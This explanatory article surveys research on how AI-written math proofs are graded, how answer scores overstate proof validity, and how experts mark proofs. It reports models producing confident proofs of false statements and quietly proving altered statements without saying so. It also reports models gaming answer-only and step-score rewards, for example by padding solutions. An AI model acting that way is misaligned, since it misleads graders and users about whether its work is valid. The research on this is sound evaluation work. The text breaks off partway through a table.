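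Suppose a model has to prove that 6 divides n³ − n for every positive integer n, and writes: "The numbers n³ and n always leave the same remainder when divided by 6, so their difference is divisible by 6." Both halves of the sentence are true, and the second follows from the first. But the first half only restates the claim, so the sentence proves nothing. A grader who tested the first half for the first thousand values of n would find no exception. The grader therefore has to check how each line of a proof is justified, as well as whether it is true.

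Invalid reasoning is especially difficult to detect in a proof of a known theorem. The training data probably contains several proofs of the theorem, so a model can reproduce the usual outline, with the right lemmas in the right order, and replace the hard step with a phrase such as "by a standard argument". A marker who knows the theorem may fill in that step from memory without noticing that the proof omits it.

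Some of these gaps show in the wording. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes a program that searches proofs for phrases such as "well-known", "clearly" and "follows immediately". It passes each sentence it finds, with some surrounding text, to a language model, which judges whether the assertion is unjustified and how serious the fault is. Good proofs contain these phrases too, so a match only marks a place to check. The search also misses gaps worded without these phrases, such as the one in the sentence about remainders above.

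### Proofs of false statements

A grader can test how readily a model argues towards a given conclusion by asking it to prove a false statement. No valid proof exists, so the grader can reject any purported proof without finding the faulty step.

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) collected more than 600 problems from 2025 competitions and used GPT-5-mini to turn each one, given its solution, into a plausible but false statement. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then improved the wording and discarded alterations that were meaningless or too easy to detect, which left 504 problems. For example, one original problem asks for all functions that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y) on a certain set of very large integers. The only such function is zero everywhere, but the altered version asks for a proof that a nonzero one exists.

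GPT-5 did best of the ten models tested, but it still offered proofs of 29% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 offered proofs of 70%. A model grader classified the responses, and it agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250.

Failure to solve the original problem explains part of this. On the proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" 48% of the false statements whose true versions it had failed to prove, and 22% of those whose true versions it had proved. Most of the other models showed a similar difference. But 22% is high for problems the model can solve, even allowing for mistakes by the small model that judged which ones it had solved.

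Petrov and colleagues call this behaviour *sycophancy*, the tendency to accept whatever a user says. But deference to the user may not fully explain it. In another experiment, they asked a model to invent a theorem, replaced its reply with a false statement, and asked it to prove what now looked like its own theorem. The rate of false proofs rose by as much as 15.6 percentage points.

Models did better when told to check the statement before proving it. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved the most, with its rate falling by 34 points. However, the gain came mainly from responses in which the model corrected the statement without saying so and proved the corrected version. These responses are better than false proofs, but they can still mislead a grader, since a valid proof has to end in the claim as stated. Asking models how confident they were barely helped. When a model generated four responses and picked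 the best one, the rate fell by only 5 to 9 points, because the model often preferred a false proof to a response in which it had spotted the problem.

All of these models date from 2025, but newer models have the same problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) covers a much wider set of tests, including 87 false research-level statements, and reports that models still frequently claim to prove such statements. It also reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A very high score on true statements therefore doesn't show that a model would reject a false one.

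These rates don't directly measure how often a model's proofs of *true* statements are invalid. But a grader can mix a few false statements into a set of proof problems and learn a lot about whether a system detects when an argument fails.

### What answer rewards teach

Rewarding only final answers in training can reinforce these shortcuts. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, give a formula for the effect. Let α be the probability that the model reasons validly, and ε the probability that invalid reasoning still produces the right answer. If valid reasoning always gives the right answer, and a right answer earns a reward of 1, then the average reward is

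α + ε(1 − α).

Suppose a model reasons validly half the time and gets the right answer from 20% of its invalid attempts. Its average reward is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Training could raise this to 0.8 by making the model reason validly 75% of the time. It could also reach 0.8 without improving the reasoning, by raising the success rate of invalid attempts from 20% to 60%, for example through better guessing. Nobody could tell from the average reward which change had happened.

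Ye and colleagues found an example of a rewarded shortcut in their training data. The problem is to find the fewest balance weighings that will identify the one counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model first weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. The two sides should weigh 3 and 8 grams, so they would differ even if every coin were genuine, and the deductions that follow have no basis. The model then answers 2, which is correct and earns the full reward.

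But the formula also shows why answer rewards often improve reasoning. Rearranged, it reads (1 − ε)α + ε, so raising α substantially increases the expected reward as long as ε is small. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. It reports that training on answers improved results by this measure, whether a model had one attempt at each problem or as many as 1,024. Ye and colleagues' own figures also suggest an improvement. Flawed reasoning accompanied 26% of a model's correct answers before training and 8% after training on answers alone. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two samples may have differed in difficulty and another language model, Claude, judged the reasoning in both.

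Yu and colleagues got less encouraging results. Training on answers made the answer depend less on the written reasoning in 19 of their 40 kinds of puzzle, and made the reasoning harder to check in 17. The reasoning reliably improved only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. This may be another effect of a large ε. If a model can learn to get the answer without the written reasoning, the reward has little influence on that reasoning. This way of reconciling the studies is tentative, because they measure different things (whether the reasoning is correct, and whether the answer depends on it).

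False positives, solutions with correct answers but invalid reasoning, also affect training data. Developers often have a model generate many solutions, keep those with correct answers and train on them. Wang and colleagues warn that the false positives among them teach the model answers instead of methods.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well

Adding a score for the reasoning to the reward may not solve the problem, because models can exploit that score too. When Ye and colleagues added the average score from a reward model that grades each step, their model learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised the average. Its accuracy on five benchmarks was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% from answer rewards alone. They had more success when they used the step scores only to select training examples. They kept correct answers with high step scores and wrong answers with low ones, and discarded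 cases where the answer and the step scores conflicted. Accuracy rose to 51.7%, and the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 8% to 6%.

Yu and colleagues found that a small amount of training on good worked solutions, before training with answer rewards, made the reasoning matter more and made it easier to check. Adding rewards for those two qualities also improved them, without reducing accuracy. Training models to reject false statements has been less effective so far. Petrov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on about 13,000 examples, most of them showing how to do this, and its rate of false proofs fell only from 55.6% to 51.0%.

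Mang and colleagues tried marking schemes, or *rubrics*. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point scheme for each training problem, with points for steps such as checking preconditions and covering every case. The team then trained a small reward model to predict the scores Gemini would give under these schemes, and used the predicted scores as the reward. For comparison, they trained the same starting model on the same problems with answer matching as the reward.

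The team measured the results with *Verified Pass@1024*, the share of problems on which at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On AIME 2024, this rose from 26.7% with answer rewards to 62.6% with marking schemes, or from about 8 of the contest's 30 problems to about 19. Across the benchmarks, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 cases to 50. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to longer solutions with more room for small slips. On the problem about the reflected point, for instance, the new model correctly proved that two rounds bring the point back, then made a mistake in an unnecessary check at the end.

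This is a large improvement, but like any pass@k score, 62.6% doesn't measure how often a single attempt succeeds. Graded only on final answers, the two models would have scored about 58% and 84%. So on about a fifth of the problems, even the better model got the right answer only through reasoning that Gemini rejected.

A more serious limitation is the reliance on Gemini, which wrote the marking schemes, provided the training scores and judged the results. Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human annotators and found no sign that it favoured their model. Of 304 solutions that people considered flawed, Gemini passed nine, eight of them from the model trained on answers. Even this 3% error rate matters when a model has 1,024 attempts. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a problem 100 times, always by bad reasoning. If Gemini's errors were independent, it would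 have about a 95% chance of passing at least one of those solutions. Real errors are probably not independent, but both published figures may well be too high. Gemini's errors don't explain the gap between the two figures, since they mostly favoured the answer-trained model.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the marking schemes. The reward model learned from the scores of a much stronger model, which might have helped even without the schemes. To find out, the team would have needed Gemini to score solutions directly. They estimated that scoring every step would take about 200 calls per problem instead of one, and decided they couldn't afford it.

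## How far answer scores and proof scores differ

Researchers measure the difference between answer scores and proof scores in two ways. Some grade the same solutions twice, once by the final answer and once by the reasoning, so that any difference comes from the grading. Others compare a system's score in a contest that asks for answers with its score in a contest that asks for proofs. Most expert marks come from proof contests, but the problems in those contests tend to be harder, so a lower score there does not necessarily mean that the system reached its correct answers through bad reasoning.

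Both methods require people to read proofs, and most samples are small. But *The Open Proof Corpus* contains more than 5,000 model-written proofs with human verdicts. It was built partly because nobody knew how final-answer accuracy relates to full proof correctness.

### Why the gap grows with difficulty

Ye and colleagues' formula for the average reward also gives the answer score. If p is the share of a system's attempts that are valid, and g the share of its invalid attempts that end in the right answer anyway, answer matching passes

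p + (1 − p)g

of all attempts. Among the attempts that pass, the valid share is

p / (p + (1 − p)g).

Suppose that g, the chance that an invalid attempt still reaches the right answer, is 0.1. On problems where half the attempts are valid, the system scores 55% on answers, and 91% of its right answers come from valid reasoning. On harder problems, where only 5% of attempts are valid, it scores 14.5%, and only 34% of its right answers come from valid reasoning. This share falls because the system makes fewer valid attempts while g stays the same, so lucky attempts account for more of its right answers.

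This calculation holds g fixed while the problems get harder. In practice g may fall, because hard problems often have elaborate answers, but it would have to drop from 10% to about 0.5% to keep the valid share at 91% when p is 0.05. Even if g were 1%, the limit that FrontierMath's contributors aimed for with blind guesses, the valid share would be 84%.

Some published studies report the gap as the difference between the two scores in percentage points, which is (1 − p)g. Others report the share of right answers that are false positives. In the example, the difference rises from 5 points to 9.5, while the false-positive share rises from 9% to 66%. The difference can't exceed 1 − p, so if a system validly solves 98% of a set of problems, answer matching can overstate its performance by at most two points.

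### The same solutions graded twice

In an early check of this kind in 2022, Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for incomplete or incorrect reasoning behind correct answers from a mid-sized version of Minerva. They examined one solution to each of 100 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with 20 questions drawn at random from each of its five levels of difficulty. The false-positive rate was below 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5.

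The rise towards level 5 fits the formula, but no level had more than 20 correct answers, so one solution could change that level's rate by five points or more. The team's overall estimate for MATH was only 8%, because it gives more weight to the easier levels, where Minerva was right more often and made fewer of these errors.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested newer open models, namely general-purpose Llama models and Qwen models specialised in mathematics. They took 100 problems from MATH, 90 from AIME and 100 from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and had annotators read solutions whose answers matched the key. For the largest Qwen model, the false-positive rate rose with the difficulty of the dataset. On AIME, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a Llama model with 70 billion, mainly because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical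 errors. A larger model therefore doesn't always reason more soundly when it reaches a correct answer. The team tested no models that reason at length before answering, so these results apply to an older generation.

Mang and colleagues did test such models, but on 32 questions chosen to provoke false positives. Their own small model, trained on final answers, had attempted each question 32 times. They kept a question only if the model had reached the right answer at least once and had reasoned invalidly every time it did so. They then gave these questions to four leading models of 2025. The last two columns below follow from their counts, treating every wrong answer as an invalid attempt:

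| Model | Right answers, out of 32 | With valid reasoning | Invalid attempts that reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 25 | 4 of 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 19 | 8 of 13 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 15 | 11 of 17 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 13 | 12 of 19 |

GPT-5 beats o4-mini by four questions when graded on answers and by twelve when graded on valid solutions. The last column gives an estimate of g, which is about 60% for all four models, so GPT-5 was about as likely as the others to reach a right answer when its reasoning was bad. Its false-positive rate was lower (14% of its right answers, against 48% for o4-mini) because it reasoned badly less often.

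A g of 60% is very high, as expected from how the team chose the questions, so the rates in this experiment don't estimate how often these models reason badly on ordinary problems. The rates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals for the false-positive rate are about 5% to 31% for GPT-5 and about 30% to 67% for o4-mini.

### More attempts, more lucky answers

Under pass@k, every extra attempt is another chance of a lucky match. Take a set of very hard problems on which each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being valid (p = 0.001), and 2% of invalid attempts reach the right answer (g = 0.02). One attempt then matches the key with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02, or about 0.021. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 64 matches is

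1 − (1 − 0.021)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.74,

and the chance that at least one of them is valid is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.06.

The system would have a pass@64 of 74%, with valid solutions to only about 6% of the problems.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that p and g are the same for every problem. Real attempts are more alike than this assumes. In their study of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Petrov and colleagues noticed that a model often tried the same wrong strategy in all of its attempts at a problem. Suppose that g is 0.1 on a fifth of the problems and zero on the rest, so that its average is still 0.02. Pass@64 is then only about 25%, while the share of problems with a valid solution stays at 6%. Any such variation between problems lowers pass@k, so 74% is the highest pass@64 that these averages allow.

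Minerva's results were less extreme than the calculation above, in which lucky answers are twenty times as common as valid solutions. Given 256 attempts per problem, it reached the correct answer at least once on 84.5% of MATH problems (its pass@256). Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected cases where majority voting (taking the most common answer) had failed and a single correct attempt had earned the pass. About 30% of these were false positives, with a correct answer but an invalid solution. The team estimated that pass@256 would still be above 68% without false positives. They nevertheless preferred to report single attempts and majority voting, partly because false positives affect those measures less.

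Wang and colleagues tested the largest Qwen model on AIME problems, comparing pass@k with a method in which a reward model picks one solution from the k attempts. Pass@k was far ahead when they graded by final answers, but its lead was much smaller after annotators removed the false positives. Many of the extra problems that pass@k had counted as solved had no valid solution among the attempts. When a reward model chose the solution, the gap between answer scores and human verdicts persisted at every number of attempts they tried.

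Mang and colleagues' results for their answer-trained model on AIME 2024 depart from the independence assumption in another way. With more attempts, the share of problems with a matching answer kept rising, but the share with a solution whose reasoning Gemini also accepted seemed to level off at around 64 attempts. If each attempt at every problem had a 0.001 chance of producing such a solution, that share would have risen from 6% at 64 attempts to 64% at 1,024. The levelling off suggests that the model had almost no chance of a valid solution on the remaining problems, and that further attempts mostly added answers that matched by luck.

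### Inequality problems with answers that are easy to hit

The widest gap in any of these studies comes from IneqMath, a benchmark of inequality problems. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) recast inequality proofs as final-answer problems, which let them grade each solution both ways. For example, "prove that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b" becomes "find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b". Another version asks the solver to choose the right relation between a + b and 2√(ab) from six options.

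The test set has 200 new problems written by medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), 96 of the constant type and 104 of the relation type. One model grader checks the final answer. Four others each check for a single fault: generalising from special cases, leaving logical gaps, rounding without justification, or miscalculating. A solution counts as correct overall only if all five graders pass it.

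Across 29 models, the overall score was as much as 65.5 points below the answer score. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% overall, and raising the limit on its output from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens (pieces of words) did not change this. Its successor o3 levelled off at about 31%. Larger models got more answers right, but their overall scores improved much less.

Since the difference in points is (1 − p)g, a drop of 65.5 points means that at least 65.5% of that model's rejected attempts had the right answer. Random guessing among six options would succeed only about 17% of the time, so it can't explain this. But a solver can try a few values of a and b to see which side is larger, or set all the variables equal and read off the constant. These shortcuts often give the right answer on inequalities without proving it.

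The strictness of the graders may also account for some of the gap. The three that look for special cases, logical gaps and rounding agreed with human labels on 91% to 96% of a development set, but the one that looks for miscalculations agreed on only 71%. A wrong rejection by any one of them fails the whole solution. The graders also fail a solution for any fault, whereas an olympiad marker might take off one point or none for a slip in arithmetic. The 65.5-point drop therefore reflects a strict standard applied to problems whose answers are unusually easy to get right, and it is a poor guide to other kinds of problem.

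### Expert marks in 2025

In *Proof or Bluff?*, human experts graded eleven models' solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 of 42 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. None of the other seven averaged more than 2.0. Yet according to Petrov and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had nearly saturated AIME, a final-answer contest.

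The four best models earned nearly all their points on Problems 1 and 4, the easiest in the contest. Their averages ranged from 4.0 to 7.0 points out of 7 on Problem 1 and from 1.8 to 5.3 on Problem 4. None averaged more than half a point on any other problem.

AIME and USAMO scores differ partly because USAMO problems are harder. A model that can't find the key idea of a USAMO problem would score badly under any grading method. Problem 5 allows a fairer comparison of the two kinds of grading because it has both an answer and a proof. In one attempt at it, QwQ found the even numbers but boxed the number 2. A lenient answer checker that read the text instead of the box would have passed that attempt, but the experts gave it no points, and QwQ averaged 0.0 points on the problem.

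Markers give partial credit for proofs, so a score in points can also overstate the share of problems that a system has validly solved. A system that earned two points out of seven on every problem would score 29% without completing a single proof. Answer matching gives no partial credit, so comparing the two scores directly tends to understate the gap between correct answers and valid proofs.

A few months later, newer models showed the same pattern. *MathArena* (2025) reports that GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the top 1% of human participants on its set of contests, yet models scored below 40% on the proofs of the 2025 IMO. The size of the gap in 2025 depended a great deal on the system tested, and specialised systems did much better on proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI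 model each earned full credit on five of that contest's six problems, for at least 35 of 42 points, or 83%.

### Expert marks in 2026

By spring 2026, ordinary commercial models had reached that level and passed it. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives scores for the same models on final-answer contests and on the 2026 USAMO, where a panel of language models marked the proofs and people then reviewed every solution:

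| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | +5.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | +12.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | −11.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | −15.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | −21.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | −31.3 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% | −21.5 |

The last column doesn't measure false positives, because the two scores come from different problems. The final-answer category includes AIME and HMMT, on which GPT-5.5 scored 97%. It also includes two sets of problems chosen because some or all of the models tried in August 2025 had failed on them, which is probably why the two strongest models did better on proofs than on answers.

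On olympiad problems, the gap between answer scores and proof scores has nearly closed for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 earned 98.2% of the available points for its proofs, so grading the same solutions another way could have added at most 1.8 percentage points. A year earlier, the best score in the expert-marked study of the USAMO was 30%. The contests had different problems, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain an improvement that large.

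Some other models still differ much more on proofs than on final answers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are four points apart on final answers and 48 points apart on proofs, which is equivalent to nearly three of the six problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than GPT-5.4 on final answers but much lower on proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that proof contests are too small to rank models reliably, which is a good reason to ignore the 6.6-point gap between Kimi K2.6 and Step 3.5 Flash. The small number of problems is much less likely to explain a 48-point gap.

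Official contest juries have also given AI systems high marks. At the 2025 Putnam, the organisers agreed to mark six AI submissions, knowing that they came from AI systems. A system that combined DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale with the proof-search method of DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave 30 of 42 points to the entry of Moshkov and colleagues, a system built on NVIDIA's open Nemotron models. That was one point more than it needed for a gold medal. The system wrote 384 proofs of each problem in its first round alone, and its own models then chose which proof to submit. Its score therefore measures the result of a large search rather than how often a single attempt by one of the models is valid, which is what most answer scores measure.

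The software around a model can affect its score as much as the choice of model. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares five models on the same IMO problems, running each in its provider's own coding agent and in AutoFyn, the agent software it describes. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its provider's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points. AutoFyn's developers were evaluating their own product, and the grading was less independent than it was for the official IMO entry. A language model other than the one that wrote the proof checked each run, and three former IMO medallists reviewed those checks. But the standard was strict, giving seven points for a complete argument and none for a proof that left an essential step unproved.

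### Where a gap remains

Systems still differ on the hardest problems. The IMO has three problems on each of two days, and Problems 3 and 6 are usually the hardest. The Nemotron system earned full marks on Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and one point each on 3 and 6. Its own model graders had scored its proofs of those two problems higher than the official graders did. Moshkov and colleagues let the search continue after the deadline, and after nearly eight and a half hours it found a better proof of Problem 6. Independent mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave that proof four points out of seven. The longer search did not improve the proof of Problem 3.

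The weaker models in the AutoFyn comparison also failed to solve Problem 3, in all eighteen of their runs. By the AutoFyn team's standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, available in 2026, solved all six problems, both in AutoFyn and in Anthropic's own coding agent. Other models produced complete proofs of the easier problems but not of the hardest. The formula predicts the same division. There can be few false positives on problems where p is close to 1, but they can make up most of the correct answers on problems where p is close to zero.

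Nobody has published a comparable pair of scores for research mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes 103 final-answer questions from recent research papers. GPT-5.5 answered 74.1% of them correctly, GPT-5.4 67.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 58.0%, but no experts marked the reasoning. The closest evidence comes from 87 false research-level statements on the same platform. A model passes if it recognises that the statement is false or admits that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed on 71.7% of the statements, GPT-5.4 on 37.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 4.5%.

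GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on olympiad proofs but still claimed to have proved more than 60% of the false statements it was given. This is a reason not to assume that the gap between answer scores and proof scores nearly disappears on research problems, as it did on olympiad problems. The 60% figure is not a false-positive rate for the model's 67.0% on research questions, however, because asking for a proof of something false invites a particular kind of mistake.

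## Marking a proof by hand

Researchers use experts' marks as the standard for testing faster ways to grade proofs. A careful marker works in this order:

1. Fix the exact statement.
2. Write the marking scheme before reading any solutions.
3. Hide who wrote each solution.
4. Check every step, and the conditions of every cited theorem.
5. Test edge cases and look for missing cases.
6. Locate the first error.
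7. Decide whether a repair is possible and how much it would take.
8. Get a second, independent mark.
9. Reconcile the two marks.

Take the problem "Prove that 24 divides n³ − n for every odd positive integer n", and suppose that a model submits this solution:

> We have n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers, so one factor is a multiple of 3. Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so the product is divisible by 2 and by 4. It is therefore divisible by 2, 3 and 4, and since 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, it is divisible by 24.

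The conclusion is true, but the argument doesn't prove it.

### Before reading the solutions

The word "odd" in the problem matters, because n = 2 gives 6, which is not a multiple of 24. The marker notes every such condition and the exact conclusion, so as to be able to tell when a solution proves something weaker. The marker also needs a rule for what a solver may cite or leave out. The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* accepted any theorem they could find immediately online. They failed solutions that omitted heavy algebra or called a step trivial when the reason wasn't obvious.

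The scheme comes before the reading because a marker who has just read a persuasive solution may be tempted to set the points to suit it. Contest organisers don't always publish a scheme. For their study of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Petrov and colleagues wrote one for each problem, using solutions from mathematics forums that they had first checked. (Nobody can do this for a new theorem, which has no known solution.) A seven-point scheme for the problem about 24 might be:

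- 1 point for factoring n³ − n, or an equivalent start
- 2 points for proving that 3 divides it
- 3 points for proving that 8 divides it, or 1 point for proving only that 4 does
- 1 point for combining the two results correctly

A complete proof by another method should still earn all seven points. For example, writing n as 2k + 1 turns n³ − n into 4k(k + 1)(2k + 1). The sum of the first k square numbers is k(k + 1)(2k + 1)/6, so the expression is 24 times that sum. A marker who only ticked off the items in the scheme would fail this proof because it does not mention 3 or 8.

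Markers may be more generous or more suspicious if they know who wrote a solution. Petrov and colleagues removed the models' names and preliminary reasoning before marking began. But they added five models after the first round, including the four that scored highest, and the solutions from these five were not fully anonymous to the judges. Favouritism could have affected the scores, but it is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one on Problem 1, where the newer version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 7.0 points and the older 0.5.

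### Finding the first error

In the solution above, the first two sentences are sound. The last one multiplies the divisors together, which is valid only if no two of them share a factor above 1, but 2 and 4 share the factor 2. The inference fails for 12, which is divisible by 2, 3 and 4 but not by 24. The solution proves only that 12 divides n³ − n.

Testing the conclusion would not reveal this error, since n = 3, 5 and 7 give 24, 120 and 336, which are all multiples of 24. It helps to try the same reasoning on other values of n. For n = 4 the expression is 60, which is divisible by 2, 3 and 4 but not by 24, so divisibility by those three numbers isn't enough to prove divisibility by 24.

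*The Open Proof Corpus* has similar errors on harder problems. In one solution, DeepSeek-R1 derived that a certain sum is at least 3 − S/3 and that S is at least 3, and concluded that the sum is at least 2. But 3 − S/3 gets smaller as S grows, so if S were 6, the bound would guarantee only that the sum is at least 1. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a triangle PBD with PB = PD, which makes the angles at B and D equal, but it concluded that the angles at P and D were equal. Gemini also cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist in more than 15 solutions, often for problems unrelated to geometry. It did this where it appeared to be stuck, so an unfamiliar citation at the hardest point of a proof is worth checking.

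Edge cases are the smallest or otherwise special values that a claim allows. Here n = 1 gives 0, which is a multiple of 24, so the claim holds, but a proof that divided by n − 1 would fail there. Missing cases are easier to overlook because no written line is wrong. An odd number leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 on division by 4, so a solution that considers only n = 4k + 1 misses half of the odd numbers. In one geometry solution, Grok 3 Mini considered only an equilateral triangle and some numerical examples, blamed the discrepancies on rounding, and concluded that the claim held for every acute-angled triangle.

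Finding the first error gives a second marker something specific to confirm or dispute. The judges in the USA Mathematical Olympiad study sorted first errors into faulty logic, unproved assumptions, a wrong overall approach and miscalculation, and found faulty logic most often. The marker still has to read to the end, because later work that doesn't depend on the error may earn points.

### Deciding the mark

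Whether an error is minor depends on how much mathematics the marker would have to supply to repair it. In the problem about 24, the solution lacks the fact that 8 divides the product. A valid proof is:

> Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and the other is a multiple of 2. Their product is therefore a multiple of 8. One of the three consecutive integers n − 1, n and n + 1 is a multiple of 3. So 8 and 3 both divide (n − 1)n(n + 1) = n³ − n, and since 8 and 3 have no common factor above 1, 24 divides it too.

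The repair is short, but it needs a fact that is neither stated nor used in the model's solution. Under the scheme, the solution earns 1 point for factoring, 2 for divisibility by 3, 1 for divisibility by 4 and none for the combination, for a total of 4 out of 7.

A second marker without the scheme might give 6, because one extra line completes the proof. The judges' guidelines for *The Open Proof Corpus* do allow a one-point deduction for a small slip, an easily handled edge case, or a skipped step that follows without much work. But the model gave an invalid reason for the step rather than skipping it, and nothing suggests that it could have given the valid one. A stricter scheme might give only 2 or 3 points, since divisibility by 8 is the hardest part of the problem. More than one scheme is reasonable, but every solution to the problem should be marked with the same one.

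The second marker should work without seeing the first marker's points or comments. When they compare notes, they should compare the errors they found as well as the totals, because two markers can both give a 4 for different reasons. If one of them missed an error, that marker rereads the passage. If they read the scheme differently, they have to clarify it and recheck any solutions the clarification affects. For the corpus, a coordinator reviewed disagreements in this way and discussed them with any judge who had unusually many.

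### Pass/fail or seven points

The corpus labels each proof only as correct or incorrect, where correct means that it would earn at least 5 points out of 7. The example therefore fails with 4 points and passes with 6. A proof can pass without being strictly valid, for instance if it omits an easy edge case. The threshold therefore matters to anyone who cites a pass rate as evidence that a system proves its claims.

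Marks out of seven carry more information than passes and fails. They distinguish a model that makes real progress from one that makes none, even when neither can finish a proof. A reader can also convert marks to passes and fails at any threshold, but not the reverse. However, partial credit needs a marking scheme for every problem. Thirteen judges graded 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems for the corpus in four weeks, and they could hardly have done so if they had first had to write a thousand schemes.

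### How often experts agree

Two judges independently marked about a tenth of the AI-written proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus* and reached the same verdict on 90.4% of them. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, cite this figure as the approximate rate of agreement in mathematics competitions with pass/fail marking, but it doesn't measure official contest marking.

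If both judges err independently at the same rate p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p of about 5%. This may be too low. Two judges who overlook the same subtle error agree with each other, and the calculation counts their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Most disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked, and clearer instructions would not have prevented these. The judges flagged fewer than 3% of all proofs as uncertain but disagreed on almost 10% of the proofs marked twice, so most disagreements probably concerned proofs that neither judge had thought borderline.

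Markers' errors, like lucky answers, matter most when valid proofs are rare. Suppose that only 5 of 100 solutions are valid, and that a marker misjudges 5% of the valid solutions and 5% of the invalid ones. The marker will pass about 4.75 valid solutions and 4.75 invalid ones, so half of the passes are wrong. If two independent markers must both pass a solution, about 0.24 invalid solutions will pass, along with 4.5 valid ones. The gain is smaller in practice because markers tend to miss the same things, but a second marker is still most valuable on problems that systems rarely solve.

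Agreement on exact marks is lower. Ospanov and colleagues had two experts mark 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each out of seven points. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions, were within one point on 85% and were within two on 94%, so they differed by three points or more on about three solutions. The team had made these solutions by inserting errors into correct proofs, with each error meant to lower the mark by a certain number of points. The experts would probably give identical marks more often on a set containing many complete proofs or hopeless attempts.

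The corpus team also tried to help judges notice errors by having OpenAI's o4-mini write a short summary of each proof and list up to four possible faults, without giving a verdict. The judges reported that this made them faster and more accurate. The summaries could also have led judges to follow the model's opinion, but when the team compared the judges' verdicts with o4-mini's own before and after introducing the summaries, it found no significant change in agreement.

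### What official marking adds to a company's claim

Companies often announce how their models did at the IMO, and readers need to know who marked the solutions. vEnhance, a marker at both contests, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) that the organisers set a marking scheme for each problem before the exam. The leaders of each national team study their own students' solutions and agree the marks with coordinators, who are markers provided by the host country.

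Official markers don't work for the AI company, and they know how they treated the same gaps in students' solutions. This matters most for proofs that take an unusual route. One commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* notes that a clean proof along expected lines is quick to mark, but with a messy one, markers must decide consistently how large each gap is.

A single point can decide the medal. Google and OpenAI each reported 35 points in 2025, exactly the threshold for gold according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026). With one point less, each would have earned silver.

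An official mark applies only to the pages a company submits. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in 2025 that the organisation could not validate the methods behind the AI results, according to The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter. The coordinators can't tell from a proof how many attempts the company discarded, how much computation it used or whether a person helped. Companies can also withhold bad results. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* raises this concern about certification and notes that the IMO publishes a student's mark even when it is zero.

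### The Olympiad claims of 2025 and 2026

The best-known claims differ in who marked them and in what the organisers are known to have confirmed:

| Entry | Claimed score | Who marked it | Stated conditions | What the organisers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | 35 | IMO organisers | Standard 4.5-hour sessions, proofs in ordinary language | The score, but not the method |
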